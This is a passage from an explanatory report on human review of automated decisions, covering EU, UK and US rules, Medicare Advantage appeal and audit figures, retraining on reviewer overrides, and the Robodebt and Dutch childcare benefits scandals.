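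Uber disputes part of this account. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the fraud suspensions concerned drivers whom the system flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. Uber says these suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber says the fraud process ended in 2021 and the rating-based deactivations ended in 2022. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

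The appeal may therefore involve a factual dispute about who took the permanent decisions, as well as a legal one. The harder legal question is whether a short suspension falls under Article 22, which covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation does not say how many lost days of work are enough. Losing an hour on a quiet night might not be enough, but a week without pay surely is for a driver with car payments. Uber's figure of 126 drivers covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many people were affected.

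The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, according to PPC Land's *dutch regulator fines uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The GDPR allows up to 4% for this kind of breach. Reuters reports that courts often reduce or overturn such fines after years of appeals.

Because the authority found no human involvement at all, it did not have to say how good a reviewer needs to be. The Amsterdam ruling of 2023 suggests that one employee with a "confirm" button would not have been enough.

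A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive, is much more explicit about cases like this one. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account, with no exception for consent or contractual necessity. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and give them the authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects these people from dismissal or discipline for doing this job. Member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. The case managers at naviHealth, who risked dismissal if they departed from the algorithm's predictions, had no comparable protection.

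The directive still relies on the GDPR for some of its concepts. In *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, Ponce Del Castillo (2026) warns that weaker GDPR rights to information would make it harder for workers to prove a violation, even if the directive stayed the same.

### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR rule applies to individual decisions, while the EU's AI Act regulates the systems used to make them. The Act divides responsibilities between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. Its human oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems.

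Article 14 is mainly about the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case
- stop the system safely

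Article 26 requires a deployer, such as an insurer or bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatically generated records for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk.

This list is modest compared with Herrmann's six levels of intervention. It includes rejecting a single result and stopping the system, but does not expressly include correcting a fact and letting the system decide again, or holding back all similar refusals until someone has repaired the scanner. A screen with "confirm", "override" and "stop" could well be enough to meet the legal requirement.

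The Act also does not require anyone to read every file. The "necessary support" it requires might include enough time, but it does not specify how much time, or what share of errors reviewers must catch. The duty about automation bias is especially easy to meet formally, because an office can warn its reviewers in a one-hour course. But the clinicians in the knee study had also been warned, and they still followed wrong diagnoses.

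The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control. As with double reading in the claims office, the second check helps much less if both people look at the same poor photograph.

Whether the knee claim counts as high-risk depends on who pays. The Act's list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide on essential benefits and services, including healthcare. For private health insurance, it includes only risk assessment and pricing. Articles 14 and 26 could therefore apply to a refusal by a public health insurer but probably not to the same refusal by a private one. Credit scoring, recruitment and decisions to dismiss workers are on the list for private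 companies too.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved the date for most case decisions to 2 December 2027. The change is in the AI part of its "digital omnibus", a package to simplify digital laws. Lawmakers adopted that part on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

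Even a provider that takes Article 14 seriously may not know enough to comply. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's software developers and compliance staff on a proposed checklist for AI recruitment systems built on another company's language model. The firm that builds the recruitment system is responsible for meeting the Act's requirements, but it may not be able to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. Recruiters then have to understand the limits of a system that its own provider may only partly understand. Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated the checklist in practice.

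### Plans to change Article 22

Another part of the omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The article would list when automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. More importantly, a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

For example, suppose a lender automates all refusals of small loans. At present, a customer can argue that automation is unnecessary because the lender has staff who could decide. Under the proposal, this argument would fail. She could still demand human intervention after the refusal, but the lender would no longer have to justify making the initial decision without human involvement.

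In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), a policy officer at the digital-rights group EDRi objects that automation could become lawful simply because a business model depends on it. The Commission's supporters can reply that the present test is uncertain, and that a customer who wants an answer in seconds gains little if a clerk could, in theory, have given it a week later. Which view is more convincing depends largely on how well the later review works.

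Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council, seem to have been sceptical. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early Council text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position mentions no change to Article 22, though it may be incomplete. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

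### The UK's more permissive rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The UK has therefore put into statute what EU regulators wrote in guidelines.

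The UK is more permissive in other respects. Mills & Reeve explain that a company can now base automated decisions on its "legitimate interests", which EU law does not allow. A British lender could refuse loans automatically without asking for consent or showing that its contracts make automation necessary. It would still have to tell customers about the decisions, let them comment and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask. Mills & Reeve add that Uber's old process might still have been illegal in the UK, because these safeguards would have applied to it.

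The more permissive rule does not cover the knee claim, because the claim involves health data. To automate a decision using such data, a UK insurer still needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the automated decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or permitted by law.

The statute doesn't specify what makes human involvement meaningful, and it lets ministers add detail by regulation. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. Judging by its earlier guidance on AI, the ICO expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and be able to go against the recommendation. A claims reviewer with 3.6 minutes per file might manage this for a two-page bill but could hardly do so for a 55-page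 file.

### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, so the requirements depend largely on the state. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start to apply to existing uses in January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A company can stay outside these rules by involving a person in the decision, and the regulations define this involvement more precisely than the European laws do. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

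If no such person is involved, the company must in principle tell people beforehand and let them opt out of the automated decision. For many decisions, it can instead let them appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the result. A company can therefore have people review every case in advance or only the cases of those who object. Reviewing only objections takes much less staff time. If 3% of 1,000 rejected customers appeal and a proper review takes 20 minutes, the work takes ten hours instead of more than 330.

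From July 2027, California's SB 947 requires corroboration before an employer disciplines or dismisses someone based on an automated system's output. If a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because he scanned too few parcels, a manager who looks at the score again and agrees with it has found no new evidence. But if she checks the maintenance log, she may discover that his scanner was broken for three days.

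This duty is more concrete than "meaningful involvement" because an inspector can check whether the file contains the additional evidence. It also addresses the problem in the knee claim, where a reviewer goes wrong by relying on what the system has already found. But corroboration helps only if it comes from a different source. A weekly report that repeats the faulty scanner's count would seem to support the dismissal without adding any evidence.

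Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has required health insurers to have a licensed doctor or another suitably qualified health professional make any decision to refuse, delay or change care because it is not medically necessary. An AI system may not make this decision, and it must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data. ProPublica's report on Cigna shows why a doctor's signature alone is not enough for such a rule to work.

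Colorado's example shows that enforcement matters as much as wording. Its first broad AI law, from 2024, provided for an appeal of certain adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible, but only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect. SB 26-189, from the 2026 session, also limits enforcement. If only one public office can act against a company, a person who suspects that nobody read her file depends on that office to pursue the matter.

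### The tests side by side

The table lists each rule's requirements for the reviewer. The GDPR row includes the regulators' guidelines because Article 22 itself does not describe the reviewer.

| Rule | What the reviewer must know | What she must be able to change | What she must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | All the relevant data | The decision | Judge the case, not just apply the output | Before the decision, or on request afterwards if an exception applies |
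| UK Articles 22A–22D | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | Be meaningfully involved | Before the decision, or on request afterwards |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | The system's abilities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | Any single output; she can also stop the system | Oversee the system, but not necessarily each case | During use, from 2 December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | Enough to be competent for the role | Automated decisions | Take any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account | Before the decision |
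| California privacy regulations | How to interpret and use the output | The decision | Review the output and other relevant information | Before the decision, or on appeal, from January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Evidence that supports the output | Discipline or dismissal | Corroborate | Before discipline or dismissal, from July 2027 |

A trained reviewer who can override any decision might have 100 files a day and confirm the refusal of the knee claim without opening the scanned letter. Her training and authority would meet much of what Article 26 of the AI Act requires, if it applied. Under the guidelines on Article 22, the decision looks solely automated because she did not consider all the relevant data. A duty of corroboration like the one in SB 947 would be the hardest to overlook, because she would have to add something to the file besides the system's own count of sessions.

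These laws regulate what a reviewer must have and do, which an inspector can check in a single case. None of them specifies how many errors she must find. As the claims office example showed, finding out whether she improves the decisions takes many cases, preferably with known answers.

### Do such rules protect people?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green's first objection is that these policies expect people to tell good advice from bad, which research suggests they cannot do reliably.

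Second, Green argues that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can buy an algorithm that it knows to be unreliable, assign an official to oversee it and claim that people remain in control. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. The law has then helped to create a moral crumple zone.

Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that its form of human oversight works. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had been able to review this justification and a democratic body had approved it. The claims office, for example, would have to test its ten reviewers with planted errors and publish how many they caught and how many correct decisions they overturned, rather than just promise that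 they will check every refusal.

His first objection is slightly overstated if it means that people cannot oversee AI. Given a checklist and enough time, the law students in the Los Angeles experiment caught most of the AI's mistakes. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people usually oversee AI badly under the conditions employers give them. If so, a law could regulate those conditions. The Platform Work Directive begins to do this by requiring enough staff and protecting them from retaliation.

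Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price give another reason to keep humans involved in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). A human reviewer can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as treating the affected person with dignity, giving reasons, taking responsibility or slowing the process down. A policy may achieve one of these purposes but not another, so legislators should say which ones they want the reviewer to serve.

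Slowing down refusals can help patients with small claims, as it did before Cigna automated the process. A law that made a person spend ten minutes on each refusal, at €45 an hour, would add €7.50 to its cost. The insurer would then have a reason to pay claims below that amount, even if its reviewers never found an error. But this protects only people with very small claims. It would not help the knee patient, because refusing her claim saves the insurer €420.

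The legal rules also give people grounds to challenge a system. Without Article 22, the French drivers would have had a much weaker case against Uber. Green could answer that this shows the value of banning certain automated decisions, not of adding a reviewer, and that Uber's next system might have a reviewer who changes nothing. Courts can address that problem, as the Amsterdam court did, but only if someone sues and the company's records show what its reviewers did.

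Requiring a person to be involved in every case can increase the number of wrong decisions. In the claims office, careful review of only the flagged claims left far fewer wrong decisions than hurried review of all claims. But the system then decides the unflagged claims alone, including some refusals, and Article 22 forbids such automated refusals unless an exception applies. If an insurer tries to comply by having the same ten people glance at every claim, its patients get worse decisions.

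The German provision for insurers suggests a solution. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 recommendations are refusals. If the system may pay the other 700 claims on its own, the ten reviewers have 12 minutes for each refusal instead of 3.6 minutes for each claim. Some wrong payments will go unnoticed, at the insurer's expense. But every patient whose claim the system recommends refusing, including the one with the knee operation, gets a reviewer with time to open the attachments. Lawmakers could require this without deciding how good people are at overseeing AI in general, though they would still need a way to check that the reviewers use the 12 minutes.

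## After the decision: appeals, audits and changes to the system

If the reviewer misses the surgeon's letter, the insurer sends the refusal and the patient has to challenge it herself. She can appeal, send a clean copy of the letter and ask for a person to decide again, a right that European law guarantees for some automated decisions. The second reviewer has an advantage over the first because the patient has told him where to look.

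### What appeals can tell an insurer

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for older people. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer decides before a treatment whether to pay for it. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy organisation KFF, insurers refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those. The data do not separate refusals that involved AI from the rest.

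For every 1,000 refusals, there were 115 appeals and 93 reversals. About four in five appeals succeeded, but the share of all refusals that were wrong could be very different, because nobody appealed the other 885. If each reversal corrected an error, that share could be anywhere from about 9%, if all 885 were right, to about 98%, if all were wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

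A reversal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. The insurer may also want to avoid an outside review, because if a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating, so an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse its decision.

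Newer figures fit this explanation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. Neither Medicaid managed care nor the marketplace has automatic outside review. The 67% is not directly comparable with the 80.7% for 2024, because it covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers.

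The reversal rate alone can be misleading, as the figures for care after a hospital stay show. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
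| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeal success rates range from 36% to 95%, but insurers reversed fairly similar shares of all their refusals. When patients appeal few refusals, the appeals they do make are not always strong. Patients of Kaiser, an insurer that generally runs its own hospitals, appealed only 1.6% of refusals in 2024. Of those appeals, 51% succeeded, the lowest rate among the large insurers.

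The nursing figures come from June 2024 and include naviHealth, the company that pressed its staff to follow an algorithm's predictions. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), found that naviHealth handled half of the requests and that insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, a response from LeadingAge, an association of care providers that had asked for the investigation, concludes that initial decisions were often wrong. That is plausible, since insurers reversed about one in six of all nursing refusals, but the figures do not show whether software or people made the mistakes.

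Insurers report only totals, so their figures also don't show who fails to appeal. Some patients probably accept the refusal because they agree with it or find another treatment. Others may be too ill to appeal, have a doctor with no time to help, or not understand the letter. In an earlier KFF survey, a quarter of insured adults had difficulty with terms their insurer used. The size of the claim must matter too, since an appeal over €42 takes about as much work as one over €420.

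### Checking files at random

An auditor who draws files at random can find errors that the system did not flag and the patient did not contest. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) randomly sampled 250 refused prior authorizations and 250 refused payments from one week in June 2019 and excluded 70 unsuitable cases. Experts in medical billing compared each file with the coverage rules, and physicians read the medical records where necessary. If a physician thought a patient had needed the treatment, a panel of three discussed the case and reached a joint decision.

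The reviewers concluded that 13% of the refused authorizations met Medicare's rules. In the same year, according to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. Out of 1,000 refusals, then, about 130 were wrong, but only 75 were appealed and slightly more than 60 were reversed. Even if every reversal corrected one of the 130, about half of the wrongful refusals remained in place. Roughly 7% to 14% of the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong, far below the 80% reversal rate among appeals. These figures are rough because the two sources cover slightly different insurers and the sample was small enough that the 13% could be off by four points or more.

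Some of the errors closely resemble the one in the knee claim. One insurer refused to cover a $3,674 drug treatment, citing a lack of medical records that it already had. Another refused to pay for a cancer patient's radiation treatment because a human reviewer had overlooked the authorization in the file.

A single file can also reveal a fault that affects many others. The sample included a refused physiotherapy bill for $108. The insurer's software had picked the wrong tax number for the provider, so the provider appeared to have no contract with the insurer. A person should have chosen the number, but a programming error stopped the software from sending such claims to anyone. The insurer discovered this only when the auditors asked for the file, and reported that the error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

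An office that wants to know its overall error rate needs a fairly large sample if errors are rare. Suppose 1% of our claims office's final decisions are wrong. With a random sample of n files and an error rate p, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

To estimate an error rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, the office needs a sample of 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.005², or about 1,520 files. The table shows what the office could conclude from samples of different sizes if exactly 1% of the files contained an error.

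| Files in the sample | Errors found | Plausible range for the true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | Under 0.1% to 5.4% |
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 1,500 | 15 | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| 9,500 | 95 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A sample of 100 files is almost useless for this purpose, and has a 37% chance of containing no errors. But 1,500 files spread over 250 working days come to only six a day. At ten minutes each, they take one of the 60 hours that the ten reviewers have each day. The required number hardly depends on how many claims an office handles, so a much smaller insurer would need a larger share of its time to learn as much.

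The calculation assumes that auditors make no mistakes. If they are only as accurate as the careful reviewers, they would catch 12 of the 15 errors in 1,500 files but also object to about 30 correct decisions. They would then report 42 errors, or 2.8% of files, almost three times the true rate of 1%. A second reading of those 42 files would remove most of the false alarms with little extra work, much as the panel of physicians did in the Medicare audit.

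Auditors must also decide which rules to judge decisions against. Many of the wrongful refusals in the Medicare sample followed the insurers' own criteria, which were stricter than Medicare's. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. The insurer allowed only one such device in that period, while Medicare's rule for walkers had no such limit. Whoever refused the walker may have applied the insurer's rule perfectly, so the insurer had to change the rule rather than review cases more carefully.

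### From a correction to a repair

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people look at many cases together and may retrain or redesign the system, or change how the work is organised. In the compliance layer, people enforce laws and contracts. One person can work in more than one layer.

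In one hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the applicants. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager who gets a warning about one recording can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. A technician can see whether scores are falling for a whole group and switch off the scoring. A compliance officer judges whether the problem amounts to unfair treatment and can also stop the system.

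In the claims office, the reviewer would pay the knee claim and report the unread letter. A technician could then find that the system had failed to read most scans from the same clinic. A compliance officer would consider what the insurer owes to patients it has already refused. This last task is easy to neglect because systemic oversight in this scheme aims to prevent future harm. Fixing this fault would help the clinic's next patients, but somebody also has to search for the old refusals and reopen them.

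Gaube and colleagues tried out their scheme by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They did not measure whether it reduces errors. In the hiring case, they noticed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The published example does not fully solve this, because it lets everyone intervene at their own discretion and never requires anyone to. An office could require the technician to investigate whenever reviewers report the same fault three times in a week.

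Herrmann describes how recorded interventions can lead to a reconfiguration, a lasting change to the system. The AI system may suggest a change, users may make a small one themselves, or they may pass a proposal to technical experts. In each case, people should make the final decision. If an automatic parking system occasionally chooses a spot too close to a tree, the driver can intervene, but if that spot is outside her home and she uses it daily, she needs a permanent adjustment.

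He does not say how many interventions are enough, and a simple count can mislead. Twenty corrections among 2,000 bills from a large hospital may mean little, while six among eight bills from a small clinic almost certainly point to a fault. Reviewers also report only the errors they notice. If they miss 60% of all errors, six reports suggest there were about 15.

### Learning from overrides

Herrmann also suggests retraining AI systems on recorded interventions, possibly with an expert approving the new version before use. The expert would need to check the training examples as well as the new version. In the claims office, the hurried reviewers override 39 recommendations a day, 20 rightly and 19 wrongly. If a system learned only from these overrides, almost half of its training examples would be wrong. Adding the recommendations reviewers accepted would not solve the problem, because the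 day's final decisions contain almost as many errors as the system's own recommendations.

When a system is retrained on reviewers' decisions, it can learn a bias they share, whereas random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of cases. Suppose reviewers tend to overturn recommended payments to patients with foreign names. After retraining, the system recommends refusing payment to more of these patients, and the reviewers agree. The override rate falls, which a manager may mistake for an improvement.

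Retraining the system on correct overrides can also teach it a wrong rule. When the reviewer pays the knee claim because of the surgeon's letter, the system records the payment but still cannot read the letter. After enough cases like this, it may learn that the insurer pays for extra physiotherapy after any knee operation. It would then approve the knee claim for the wrong reason, and also approve claims from patients with no medical grounds. The scanner fault would remain and be harder to notice.

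It would be safer to train the system on cases that a second person has decided independently, with machine-readable reasons for each decision. The office should keep some audited files out of the training data and test the new version on them before using it. These files should include cases that the old system decided without human review, because overrides exist only for cases that a person reviewed. The office should also compare error rates between groups of patients, since a change that reduces errors on average can increase them for one group.

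### Two scandals in which the rule was wrong

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. When people did not provide fortnightly details, the scheme spread the annual figure evenly across the year.

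Suppose a waiter earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses his job and lives on benefits for the last 13 fortnights. He earns nothing while receiving benefits, so he is entitled to them. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. He then appears to have earned A$13,000 while on benefits, and the government demands repayment.

In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people.

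Robodebt's software compared two sets of records and did simple arithmetic, so it was not AI in the sense of machine learning. Officials had previously investigated discrepancies between the records, but the scheme removed most of this work and left people to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips several years old. Human review would have helped if officials had looked for the real fortnightly earnings. An official who only checked the calculation would have found no error, because the fault was the assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight.

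Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. Some people won their cases at a tribunal as early as 2017. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal to the next level, where a ruling would have been public. The government could therefore accept defeat in single cases and continue averaging in the others. The commission also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that it did not fit the law, but the lawyers did not have the power to stop it.

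In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the highest administrative court for these cases upheld a harmful all-or-nothing rule for years, until October 2019. The tax authority paid parents an allowance in advance. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, it could reclaim the allowance for the entire year. A parent missing proof of a €100 payment might have to return €10,000. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020), a parliamentary committee blamed the government, the legislature and the judges as well as the tax authority.

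AI played a limited part. The tax authority used a self-learning model to select applications for staff to check. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether applicants were Dutch citizens as a factor, and judged this discriminatory. But officials handled the selected files, and some of the harshest investigations began with human suspicions about childcare agencies. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which parents were checked, but not how much a missing receipt cost them.

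In both countries, only people who could change the rule and reopen old cases could provide a remedy. The remedy took years, and refunds could not undo all the harm. The Australian commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

### Reviewing before or after

Review before a decision takes effect can prevent harm, but it delays every case a person has to read. Appeals delay only the disputed cases, though often for longer. In Medicare Advantage, the typical insurer took about a day to answer a non-urgent request in 2025. KFF reports that when insurers refused care after a hospital stay, patients waited an average of five to six more days for it. Many also had to pay part of the cost of each extra day in hospital.

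| | Review in advance | Appeal | Audit and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every reviewed case waits, perhaps overnight | The affected person waits days or months | Later cases benefit after weeks or months |
| Cost | Staff read every selected file | Staff read fewer files, but patients and doctors do part of the work | Staff read a small sample, repair the fault and reopen old cases |
| Harm | Reviewers can prevent it | Money may arrive too late to undo it | Past harm remains unless someone reopens the cases |

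Appeals look cheaper to an insurer partly because it does not pay for the patient's time. Suppose the system recommends 300 refusals a day, of which 30 are wrong. Reviewing them all in advance, at 12 minutes each, takes 60 hours and corrects 24 of the 30 if reviewers detect 80% of the errors. If the insurer relies on appeals instead, and 15 of the wrongly refused patients and 20 of the correctly refused ones appeal, the work takes less than 12 hours at 20 minutes per appeal. But even if every appeal is decided correctly, 15 patients remain wrongly refused, compared with six under advance review. Advance review takes about 48 more hours and protects nine more patients. At €45 an hour, that costs roughly €240 per additional patient protected, not counting the few payments that reviewers would wrongly approve.

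Reviewing a decision before it takes effect makes most sense where an error would cause harm that money cannot repair, as when a patient stops treatment because she cannot pay. If a patient has already had her physiotherapy and can afford to wait for an appeal, winning it will largely repair the harm.

When review comes after the decision, an insurer can reduce the harm by suspending the decision's effects until it has dealt with the appeal. For the knee claim, it would pay €70 per session in the meantime. If the refusal turns out to be right, the insurer should bear the loss unless the patient acted dishonestly. Reclaiming the money could leave her with a debt she cannot pay. Many Dutch parents' problems began with debts like this.
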